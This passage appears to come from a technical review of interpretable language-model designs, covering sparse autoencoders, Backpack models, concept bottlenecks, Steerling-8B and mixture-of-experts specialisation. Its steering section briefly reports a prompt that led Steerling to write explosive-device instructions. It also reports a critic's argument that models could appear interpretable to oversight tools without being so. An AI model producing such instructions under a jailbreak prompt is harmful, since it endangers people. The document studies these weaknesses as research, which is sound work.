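The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the second term with TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

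The triangle shows why this can undo superposition. Suppose the model's activation is (−0.5, 0.87), the arrow for the second feature. An autoencoder that has learned the three arrows computes readings of −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 1 and 0. The decoder then multiplies the second arrow by 1, which recovers the original activation. Nobody has to supply the arrows, because training finds directions that rebuild many different activations from only a few features at a time. The autoencoder also trains on squared error, so it avoids the pressure towards polysemantic neurons that arose in the four-token example.

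Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. One of its features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron in the model responds as specifically to Arabic script.

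One of the authors, working blinded, then scored 162 features and neurons on examples from the full range of activation strengths. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not even guess what a neuron represented, and the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

### What the reconstruction loses

A sparse autoencoder does not make a model less competitive in the usual sense, because users still get the original model. Its drawbacks are that it takes compute to train and fails to capture part of the model.

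Researchers test an autoencoder's reconstruction by running the model with it in place of the original activations and recording how much the loss rises. Bricken and colleagues compared this rise with the rise caused by setting the MLP layer's activations to zero. By that measure, their main autoencoder recovered 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

These percentages can make a reconstruction look better than it is. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2%. But with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, which amounts to roughly a tenfold compute penalty.

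Both figures can be true because zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction recovers most of the difference. Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats and zeroing the stream raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of that difference still leaves the loss 0.18 nats, or 9%, too high. Under the Kaplan scaling law without a floor, closing that gap would take more than five times the training compute. And Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at only one point, five sixths of the way through the network.

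The features in a reconstruction may not be readable either, so Gao and colleagues tried a harder test on GPT-2 small, which is older and much smaller than GPT-4. They replaced each feature's activations with those predicted by a simple automatic explanation built from short token patterns. With these replacements, GPT-2 small predicted text better than a model that uses only the previous token, which is a weak baseline. They also reported that many of the activations they sampled from GPT-4's features did not yet have a single clear meaning.

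In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Increasing the size brought diminishing returns, as 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. Gao and colleagues later cut the share of such dead features to 7% with a different training method.

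Some of the features helped explain how the model reached an answer. When Claude had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the features with the largest effect on the answer "Sacramento" included ones for Bryant, California and capitals. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, so strong activation was a poor guide to importance here too. The paper describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

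According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the autoencoder has to be trained only once, and searching its millions of features then takes little compute. But the researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They expected that finding all of them, in all layers, would take much more compute than training the model had, and said this would not be tenable without far more efficient methods. Analysing an ordinary model instead of pretraining an interpretable one therefore saves compute only if a partial account of the model is enough.

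### Doubts about the features, 2025–2026

Researchers still train sparse autoencoders on a large scale, as the title of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests, and still judge them partly by how much they raise the model's loss. Recent criticism is more about whether the features that autoencoders find are features of the model itself.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which features an autoencoder learns, even in a very simple case. Suppose every activation is a multiple of one direction, v. An autoencoder could use v as a feature, but it could also use two features that both point partly along v and have equal and opposite components perpendicular to it. When both features are active at equal strength, the perpendicular components cancel and the sum is exactly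 v.

The sideways parts can be arbitrarily large, so each feature may be almost perpendicular to the only direction the model uses. Infinitely many autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly in this way, and two of them can have almost unrelated features. Switching off one feature of a pair could also cause an arbitrarily large error, because nothing would cancel the other's sideways part. The proof shows that low reconstruction error is not enough to rule out such features, but not that autoencoders trained on real models learn them.

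A reconstruction can also preserve information in a form that the model can't use. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for keeping chosen information readable after compression, but its guarantees apply to new readouts that researchers fit to the reconstruction. The paper states that these guarantees do not cover the original model's later layers, whose weights are fixed.

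Even if researchers found the correct features, they would still have to explain the connections between them. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) discuss weights that arise because features share space and that make it harder to tell how one feature affects another. They came to see these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining the whole model.

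### The effect on architecture work

A company that trains large models could accept autoencoders much more easily than SoLU. A new activation function has to be added before an expensive training run, and the people responsible for that run have to accept the risk of a worse model. An autoencoder can't make the model worse, and if the autoencoder turns out badly, researchers lose only the compute they spent on it and can train a better one on the same model later. Templeton and colleagues studied the production version of Claude 3 Sonnet.

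Researchers continued to look for better activation functions, but for use inside the autoencoder. Gao and colleagues found that TopK balanced sparsity and accuracy better than ReLU and two other alternatives. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that another new design had lower reconstruction error in all eight of the paper's main comparisons, which used three small open models. Experiments like these take far less compute than pretraining a language model for each candidate function.

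The case for changing the model itself became narrower but did not disappear. Autoencoders find only some of a model's features, and ruling out a dangerous behaviour requires knowing about the rest. They are also a weak tool for removing knowledge, because suppressing a feature while the model runs leaves the weights that produced it in place. *Scaling Monosemanticity* adds that many features are probably spread over several layers, so suppressing one at a single point may leave part of it active elsewhere.

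## 2023–2026: Models that predict through readable components

Sparse autoencoders look for readable features in a trained model and find only some of them. A few research groups instead built models that compute their output from parts a person can inspect, so that anyone can calculate how much each part contributed. An ordinary transformer still does most of the computation in these designs and is as opaque as before, but the readable parts restrict what information it can pass to the output.

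### Backpack language models

After the words "The CEO believes that", a typical language model gives "he" a higher probability than "she". This preference comes from the word "CEO", since replacing that word with "nurse" reverses the preference. But a transformer mixes each word with its context in every layer, so an edit that removes the preference in one sentence may have a different effect in another. In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) wanted parts that they could edit once, with a predictable effect in every sentence.

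Their design gives each word (strictly, each token) 16 sense vectors, which stay the same in every context. The model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, with different weights:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ · C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is the l-th sense vector of word xⱼ, and α is its non-negative weight, which a transformer computes from the passage. The output matrix then converts the sum oᵢ into token scores, as in an ordinary transformer. Because this last step is linear, multiplying a sense vector by the output matrix shows exactly which tokens' scores it raises, and context changes only the size of its contribution.

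At a weight of 1, one sense vector of "nurse" might raise the score of "she" by 2 more than the score of "he". In a sentence where its weight is 0.5, the vector would raise the score of "she" by only 1 more, making "she" about 2.7 times more likely relative to "he". Where its weight is 0.1, the factor would be only about 1.2. Deleting the vector would remove exactly these effects if the weights stayed the same.

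The vectors don't correspond to dictionary senses. For the word "science", one vector favours "fiction" and "literacy", which often follow it, and another favours "replication" and "citation".

Hewitt and colleagues trained three Backpacks, each on 52 billion tokens of web text, and compared each with a standard transformer the same size as the one inside it. The last column below is an estimate from the trend across the three standard transformers.

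| Backpack parameters | Standard transformer parameters | Backpack perplexity | Standard perplexity | Equivalent size of the Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 million | 30 million | 31.5 | 34.4 | about 37 million |
| 100 million | 70 million | 23.5 | 24.5 | about 79 million |
| 170 million | 124 million | 20.1 | 20.2 | about 126 million |

The Backpacks roughly matched or beat their baselines on perplexity, but they had more parameters and used more compute. From smallest to largest, the three Backpacks did as well as standard models 7%, 21% and 26% smaller. The penalty seems to grow with scale, although three small models are weak evidence for a trend. The largest Backpack did better than its baseline on a test of long-range prediction (37.5% against 34.9%) and worse on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

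Hewitt and colleagues call the extra parameters a tax for the interface and found that Backpacks took longer to converge. They could not train larger Backpacks and say it is fundamentally uncertain whether the design stays viable at scale. Running a trained Backpack would take less computation than its parameter count suggests, because it can look up its sense vectors in a table.

### Editing a sense vector

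The researchers inspected the vectors and noticed that sense 10 of many profession words carried a gender stereotype. To measure the bias, they took prompts such as "My CEO said that" and divided the probability of the more likely pronoun ("he" or "she") by that of the other. An unbiased model would average 1, and their Backpack averaged 4.34. Setting sense 10 of the profession word to zero reduced this to 2.88, and tuning the amount removed for each profession reduced it to 2.16. In a standard transformer, a comparable edit that removed a gender direction from the word's embedding only reduced the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

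So sense 10 carried much of the bias, but not all. Some of the rest may come from the other 15 vectors, and some from the weights. The edit doesn't change the input to the transformer that computes the weights, so the word "nurse" could still lead it to give more weight to some other word's vector that makes "she" more likely.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge the general form of this problem. If a passage supplies enough independent sense vectors, a sufficiently complex network could combine them as arbitrary building blocks to produce any prediction. In a model with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2 small, about 48 words supply 768 vectors, although the ban on negative weights limits how they can be combined. They say Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they believe no architecture is. The design guarantees how a vector affects the scores, but this is useful only if the vector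 has specialised in something a person wants to control.

They also tried editing facts by removing the part of each "MacBook" vector that pointed towards "Apple" and adding a matching part that pointed towards "HP". The edited model then wrote fluently about HP in a passage on the MacBook. The demonstration had only a few samples, so there is no success rate.

The method suits languages and vocabularies in which each token has its own meaning, and the researchers warned that word fragments are hard to interpret. *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models* (2023) applied the same weighted sum to Chinese characters.

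### Codebooks and concept bottlenecks

Unlike a Backpack, which restricts the model's final step, *Codebook Features* (2023) restricts steps inside the network. It replaces a layer's activations with a combination of a few vectors, called codes, from a learned list called the codebook. A researcher can then describe the layer's state by naming the active codes instead of listing thousands of numbers.

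A codebook with 1,000 entries, any eight of which could be active, would still allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. That is 64 bits of information, while identifying one token from GPT-2's vocabulary takes fewer than 16. The codes are also unlabeled, so someone has to work out what each one means from the text that activates it.

Information can also bypass a codebook. The design places codebooks after the MLP layers or the attention heads, before their outputs are added to the residual stream, and leaves the stream itself intact because deep networks are hard to train without it. A codebook on the MLP layers therefore doesn't limit what the attention heads add or what the stream already carries.

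Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020 for classification, have components that are named in advance. The model first scores a list of human concepts and then computes its answer from those scores. For example, a model that predicts the star rating of a restaurant review might first score "slow service" and "good value".

Somebody has to label the training data with concepts, which is laborious. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) criticises an earlier text system for needing several GPT-4 queries per passage, which limited it to 250 passages from its datasets. The paper's own design needs no such queries for new text and can also generate text. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) adds a concept layer to a protein language model, which lets a user control a property of the whole sequence while the model generates it token by token. *Gated Concept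 Adapters* (2026) lets selected layers learn their own concepts instead of using a fixed list, but these concepts are not named in advance.

Predicting ordinary text is harder than classification because no list of concepts covers everything that determines the next word. Later generative versions therefore added a channel for information outside the named concepts. Steerling-8B, the largest model of this kind, has two such channels.

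### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, a company, released Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, in February 2026. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token to its context, to human concepts and to training data. The company published a full account in June, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. It works through text in blocks of 64 tokens. At each position a transformer with 32 layers produces a vector h, and a concept module splits it into three parts:

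h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 labelled concepts. The second, û, is a similar sum for 101,196 concepts that the model learned without labels. The residual, ε, is the remainder. The finished model uses at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts at each position. The output matrix is linear here too, so each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the concepts and the residual.

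To get the labels, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short stretches of text. Guide Labs grouped the 14 million distinct tags into concepts such as "English Football", then trained a smaller model to label the whole training corpus. Steerling learned to predict these labels while it learned to predict text.

### The cost of the concept module

Guide Labs estimated the module's penalty by training small models with and without it on the same data, over a range of compute budgets. This is the fairest comparison for any design in this section because it accounts for compute. The company concludes that the penalty is small and stays constant with scale. It reports the penalty as a change in the fitted scaling exponents, which is hard to convert into an amount of extra compute.

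The fits also implausibly put the loss floor for models that predict the next token at 1.86 nats without the concept module and 1.19 with it, though the floor should depend on the text and not on the module. If those floors were right, readable models would eventually beat ordinary ones by a wide margin. The models were probably too small for the fits to locate the floor accurately. In the smallest, the concept module made up 89% of the parameters, which Guide Labs itself thinks distorted the exponents. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the experiment's largest compute budget, and its loss of 2.72 nats was 0.11 higher than the fit predicted.

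The module accounts for 4% of Steerling's 8 billion parameters. The company expects that share to fall below 1% at frontier scale, but this assumes the list of concepts stays the same, and the company hopes to expand it to millions. In the current layout and at Steerling's width, a million labelled concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, roughly as many as the whole model has now.

No ordinary 8-billion-parameter model has been trained on the same text as Steerling, so Guide Labs compared it with six open models of similar size, which had 2 to 16 times as much training compute and different data. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, and the six averaged 57.8%. It beat two of them, LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), but only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Steerling's GSM8K score rose from 14.0% to 44.4% after an extra training phase that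 included more mathematics. Without GSM8K, Steerling averages 52.9%, LLaMA2 54.0% and DeepSeek 54.6%. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept module can be reasonably capable, but they can't separate the module's effect on performance from the effects of data, compute and the diffusion method.

All these figures come from Guide Labs, which has released software for running Steerling but not the training code. Outsiders can therefore examine the finished model more easily than they can check the trade-offs of adding the module.

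### Paths around the named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* overstates the concept module's role when it says that the module forces every prediction through concepts that humans can interpret. Of the three parts in the equation, only k̂ is made of named concepts. The parts always add up to h because ε is defined as whatever the concepts miss. So when nobody is steering the finished model, its output matrix receives the same vector as it would without the concept module. For the same reason, the breakdown of a score would be just as exact if the concept vectors were random.

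In a test, Guide Labs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model without the residual term ε, which its package page describes as a small correction. The loss was higher throughout training, and the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options per question, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guide Labs called the penalty large and kept the residual.

The company randomly dropped the residual, ε, during training so that the model would rely on it less. It reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's scores. This figure includes both labelled and unlabelled concepts, so the labelled share is smaller. The calculation also adds absolute values, so contributions that cancel out still count. If labelled concepts contribute +5 to a token's score, unlabelled concepts −5 and the residual +1, concepts account for 91% by this measure, even though the net score equals the residual's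 contribution.

The unlabelled concepts can also be readable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes concepts for British spelling, typing errors and broken Unicode. But researchers have to find and name these concepts after training, much as they do with the features of a sparse autoencoder.

A concept may also encode information that its label doesn't mention, which researchers call concept leakage. In an example from Guide Labs, a concept labelled "sports" might also encode gender. The breakdown would still give the concept's effect on the score correctly, but the label would describe only part of what the concept encodes.

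One of the company's experiments suggests that labels can drift in this way. Early in training, the company fed the correct concept labels to the output step in place of the model's own predictions, then gradually did so less often. It reduced the share of cases using the correct labels to half in one small model and to zero in another. Both models predicted text equally well, but when a language model rated how well the tokens each concept favoured matched its label, on a scale from 1 to 5, the first scored about 3.7 and the second about 2.6.

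Steerling-8B scored 3.77 on the same scale, even though Guide Labs had phased out the correct labels by the end of training. In a Guide Labs study, people rated the company's labels slightly above human-written ones (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5). The study tested whether a label fits the words typical of the text that carries it, so it is stronger evidence for the list of concepts than for any claim about the vectors inside the model.

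An outside commenter, simulus, argued in the LessWrong post *simulus shortform* that training a model to match an interpretability tool's labels could make it look interpretable without the labelled concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. This is partly wrong for Steerling, because every active concept adds its vector to the sum that produces the scores. The objection is stronger for the 32 layers before the concept module. They could determine the answer through computation that the concepts don't describe, and the module would then divide the result into concepts.

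Guide Labs says in its technical account that its guarantee covers specific questions about contributions, not every neuron or attention head. It also lists leakage and an overused residual as failures that training has to prevent. Its main defence against overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts is a penalty on their correlation, which captures only linear relationships.

### Suppressing a concept

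Steering changes a model's output by strengthening or weakening a concept while the model runs. In Steerling, subtracting a concept's contribution from the token scores suppresses the concept, but it also raises the scores of tokens that the concept had lowered. For example, if a publishing concept raises the score of "Publisher" by 2 and lowers that of "problem" by 1, subtracting three times its contribution lowers "Publisher" by 6 and raises "problem" by 3. Guide Labs saw this happen with "problem" and "breakpoints", so it now subtracts only from tokens whose scores the concept raises. It also pushes the vectors in earlier layers away from the concept, so suppression does not rely on the concept module alone.

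Strengthening a concept works by adding its vector in those earlier layers. After the main phase of training this was unreliable. Roughly a third of the concepts never became active however strongly the company pushed, a failure it links to rarer concepts. It then trained the model specifically to respond to steering. A language model scored the results from 0 to 2, over 72 concepts in the tests of the first checkpoint:

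| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting did but produced worse text, and its combined score only matched prompting's. The comparison isn't quite fair because the prompting score comes from the earlier checkpoint.

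Steering could be more useful than prompting when the user is trying to get harmful text, because a prompt is a poor defence against that user. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes a prompt that led Steerling to write instructions for explosive devices, and presents suppressing the responsible concepts as the fix. This is the company's own example, not a measured success rate. As with sparse autoencoder features, suppressing a concept does not remove the knowledge from the weights.

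## Mixture of experts: adopted for efficiency, then studied for localised knowledge

While a few groups were building readable parts into transformers, developers of large models adopted a modular design, the mixture of experts, for efficiency rather than readability. It replaces the MLP layer with many separate networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call this the dominant way to scale language models and say that developers chose it mainly to save computation.

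The mixture-of-experts design looks a lot like what safety researchers wanted. If one expert contained all of a model's knowledge of virology, a developer could delete that expert and keep the rest without making the model less competitive. But the fact that experts save computation does not show that they divide up knowledge in this way.

### One token through the layer

Each mixture layer has a router, a matrix that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert. A softmax converts the scores into shares g, and the layer runs only the k experts with the largest shares. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, write the output as

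y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, usually a small MLP.

Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the router gives a token the scores (2, 0, 1, −1). The softmax turns these into shares of about 0.64, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.03, so the layer runs only the first and third experts. If the first expert outputs (1, 0) and the third outputs (0, 2), the layer adds 0.64 · (1, 0) + 0.24 · (0, 2) = (0.64, 0.48) to the residual stream. Some models first rescale the two chosen shares so that they add up to 1.

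Consecutive tokens may go to different experts. Each layer has its own router and experts, so the third expert in one layer has no particular connection to the third expert in the next.

Developers like mixture-of-experts models because they need less computation per token than dense models of the same total size. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of six open models studied in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active on each token. At two operations per parameter, a token takes roughly 6 billion operations, compared with 70 billion in a dense model of the same total size. Adding more experts increases the total but barely changes the computation per token, since each token still uses the same number of experts (k) and only the router grows. The hardware still has to hold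 all 35 billion parameters in memory.

The extra parameters improve predictions. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) trained dense and mixture models at four compute budgets. Like earlier work, the study found that the mixtures made better use of the same compute.

The computation saved doesn't depend on what each expert stores, so a mixture would save just as much if each expert held a random slice of every subject. A passage on one subject may also use most of the experts, even though each token uses only a few. If each token used 8 of 128 experts in a layer, chosen at random, a passage of 50 tokens would use about 96% of that layer's experts. Real routing isn't random, so the figure for a real passage depends on how strongly the experts specialise.

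### Load balancing

Unless training corrects for it, a router tends to favour a few experts. Those experts then get more training and become more useful, so the router picks them even more often and the others are little used. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Demons in the Detail* that developers usually spread the experts over many processors, so this imbalance also overloads some processors while others sit idle.

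Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss to the training objective:

N · Σ fᵢ · Pᵢ

Here N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. The loss is lowest when every expert gets an equal share of the tokens.

The effect on specialisation depends on which tokens the developer counts. In large training runs, each processor handles a small batch of only a few sequences, often all from one domain, and most open-source training software computed the loss separately within each small batch. Suppose there are two experts and two small batches, one of code and one of prose, and each token goes to a single expert with a share close to 1. The loss then takes these values:

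| What the router does | Loss computed within each batch | Loss computed over both batches |
|---|---|---|
| Sends all code to one expert and all prose to the other | 2 | 1 |
| Splits each batch evenly between the experts | 1 | 1 |

The router that separates code from prose gets the worst possible score when the loss covers one batch at a time, even though both experts do the same amount of work overall. The loss does not penalise the separation when it covers both batches together.

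Qiu and colleagues, who include members of Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the two approaches by sharing the counts fᵢ across processors. Where they had too few processors, they also added up the counts over successive small batches. With narrow balancing, experts were used about equally often on code, mathematics and English literature. With wide balancing, some experts became clear favourites for a domain, and perplexity fell in every comparison:

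| Total and active parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity, narrow balancing | Perplexity, wide balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion, 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 or 512 | 8.17 | 8.04 |
| 3.4 billion, 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 or 512 | 7.35 | 7.20 |
| 15 billion, 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 or 512 | 5.78 | 5.60 |
| 43 billion, 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 or 128 | 5.86 | 5.78 |

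These gains are about 0.01 to 0.03 nats, and the researchers put the slowdown at under 3% with suitable settings. The variety of tokens mattered more than their number, since balancing over a small random sample drawn from the whole batch gave almost as low a perplexity as the full count (8.041 against 8.038).

In this case, stronger specialisation by domain came with better performance. Loosening a constraint on the router could have produced both, so the specialisation may not have caused the improvement.

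Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, offer a mathematical explanation for the effect of narrow balancing. They model each token's vector as a part shared by all the tokens plus a part of its own. A router that minimises a simplified load-balancing loss must then ignore the shared part, because that part pushes every token towards the same experts. In a batch of only code, whatever marks the text as code is probably in the shared part. The paper reports signs that the router in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model trained with such a loss, suppresses a shared direction, but no such signs in two models that balance their experts without the loss.

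The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar pattern in DeepSeek's own experiments, where a model balanced without the extra loss had more specialised experts than one balanced sequence by sequence. The report also gives two possible drawbacks: certain sequences or small batches may overload some experts, and so may a change in subject once the model is in use. For example, if a model had experts for code and most users asked about code one morning, part of the hardware would be overloaded and part of it idle. Separation by subject may therefore improve quality but make a model more expensive to serve.

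### What trained experts respond to

Researchers have disagreed for years about how experts specialise. Some found that experts respond to particular tokens or pieces of syntax, while others found that the router sends text from different domains to clearly different experts.

Depth in the network explains some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues point out that the router is only a matrix, so tokens with similar vectors must get similar scores. A token's vector depends mostly on the token itself in early layers and more on context in later ones. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sent the word "apple" to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence as in code, but the overlap shrank in later layers.

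Wang and colleagues also found patterns that are hard to interpret. In some deep layers, the model used nearly the same experts to read texts from unrelated domains, but the experts left idle at that stage still mattered when it began to write. This complicates removing a subject by deleting experts, because the experts that are active when the model reads questions about virology might not be the ones that help to write the answers.

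Lasy and colleagues argue against expecting an expert to match one subject. Text contains far more narrow topics than a layer has experts, so each expert has to handle several. They propose that an expert's topics are often unrelated, for the same reason that unrelated features share neurons. Topics that rarely occur together interfere with each other less, so one expert can handle, say, both anatomy and court procedure.

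To test this, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, described each feature in words, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would fall in one cluster. An expert's features fell in an average of 11.3 clusters in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of the smaller OLMoE-1B-7B. Random assignment would give about 16.6, so the experts had only loose themes.

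The numbers depend on how finely the clusters divide meaning. With 50 clusters, a broad subject such as medicine could fill several, so an expert that handled only medicine might still score well above 1. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that each expert handles one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against the idea that each handles one broad subject.

Herbst and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion, that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. They had a language model describe hundreds of experts from passages on which each was highly active. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with an expert whose features fall in 11 clusters. The studies may differ because Lasy and colleagues asked what makes the router choose an expert at all, while Herbst and colleagues looked for passages on which the expert had a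 large effect. In the softmax linear unit study, neurons also looked more coherent when evaluators saw only their strongest activations.

### Superposition inside the experts

An expert can serve several topics and still have readable neurons. Herbst and colleagues tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a concept from a chosen number of neurons. If a single neuron is enough, the concept has something close to its own neuron, whereas a concept that takes dozens to detect is spread out.

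One study probed 12 models for 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code. The probes worked better on mixtures than on dense models with similar active parameter counts, and the gap was largest when a probe could use only one neuron. They also worked better on OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total, than on the dense OLMo-7B, so the greater number of parameters in a mixture does not seem to explain the result. Individual neurons were less readable in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about a sixteenth.

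In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) report the same trend in their experiments, where representations were more often single-meaning when a smaller fraction of experts was active. Unlike the dense toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied, their mixtures did not switch abruptly between shared and separate representations as features became rarer or less important. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that mixtures could become easier to interpret without performing worse.

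One possible explanation is that routing makes rare features more common within an expert. Suppose a feature is present in 0.5% of tokens, and the router sends all of them to an expert that handles a sixteenth of the text. The feature is then present in 8% of that expert's tokens, so there is less to gain from making it share a neuron.

The probing results need some caution. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done part of the sorting. They also kept the best result over all layers and experts. A high score shows that some neuron detects the concept well, but the same neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in the test. The test also covered only 58 concepts, a tiny sample of the concepts a language model represents.

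### Subject knowledge across expert boundaries

Zhou and colleagues looked for subject knowledge in individual neurons instead of whole experts. They measured how much each neuron added to the layer's output, taking into account the router's share for its expert, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. All but code came as both free text and multiple choice, making nine groups.

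Across the six models, two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random selection would give about 6%. Text from one group tended to reach the same experts, but this explains only part of the overlap within groups. That overlap was on average 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if each expert contributed as many neurons as it actually did, but chosen at random.

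Trained mixtures do organise knowledge by subject to some extent. For each group, the researchers identified the experts that held more than their share of neurons selected for that group alone. These experts made up 13–23% of the total and held 66–83% of such neurons. The router also favoured them for that group's text, by anywhere from 4 percentage points in the oldest Qwen model to 26 in Qwen3. Experts can lean towards one domain and still contain neurons for many others, which helps explain why earlier studies disagreed.

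A developer who wanted to remove a subject such as medicine could delete the experts that lean towards it, but this would also delete whatever else those experts hold and leave between a sixth and a third of the medical neurons in place elsewhere. Deleting the top medical neurons individually would be more precise, but only 28–40% of the top neurons for a group of text were exclusive to that group. Some of this sharing is harmless when removing medicine, because the two formats of medical text count as different groups, but much of the rest presumably reflects general language ability that every subject needs.

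A standard mixture therefore uses only some of its parameters for each token, but does not separate them cleanly by subject. Roland and colleagues similarly judged that learned routers do not separate domains reliably, and left the router out of their own design. Zhou and colleagues used their map of neurons for compression instead of removal. Keeping the most important 75% of neurons preserved 91–98% of average performance, and keeping half cut memory use by 36–43%.

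### DEMix: one expert per labelled domain

A developer who wants experts to match subjects can assign each expert a subject by hand. Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) did this in *DEMix Layers*. They replaced every MLP layer with eight experts, one for each source of text, including medical papers, court opinions and Reddit comments. During training, every token in a document goes to the expert for that document's source, so there is no learned router or load-balancing loss.

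Some evidence suggested that choosing experts by hand could improve performance. The abstract of *Models with Conditional Computation Learn Suboptimal Solutions* reports that learned routing did substantially worse than sensible hand-made rules in various settings, and that supervising the routing on a small fraction of examples helped.

Gururangan and colleagues gave each DEMix model and its dense baseline the same hardware and about 48 hours of training. Each processor held the same number of parameters in both cases, but DEMix spread different experts across the processors, so a DEMix model had four to five times as many parameters in total. The fairest baseline is a dense model trained, like DEMix, on equal amounts of text from each source.

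| Parameters per processor | Total parameters in DEMix | Perplexity, dense model on balanced data | Perplexity, DEMix with the source known | Perplexity, DEMix with experts mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 512 million | 19.9 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| 350 million | 1.8 billion | 15.8 | 15.5 | 14.7 |
| 760 million | 3.8 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 7.0 billion | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.4 |

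With one expert per document, DEMix clearly outperformed ordinary dense models at the smallest size, but the dense models caught up as they grew and were slightly better at the largest. At that size, DEMix was worse on general web text, news and Reddit, which overlap with other sources and so benefit from sharing parameters.

The last column shows results with a fix for this overlap. The model estimates how likely the text is to come from each source, based on how well each expert has predicted it so far, and mixes the experts in those proportions. This restored the advantage but requires predictions from all eight experts, which gives up part of the saving in computation. At the largest size, a much simpler baseline, a dense model with a source label at the start of each passage, also reached 13.4 on text from the eight sources, but it did worse on text from new sources (18.0, against 17.0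 for mixed experts).

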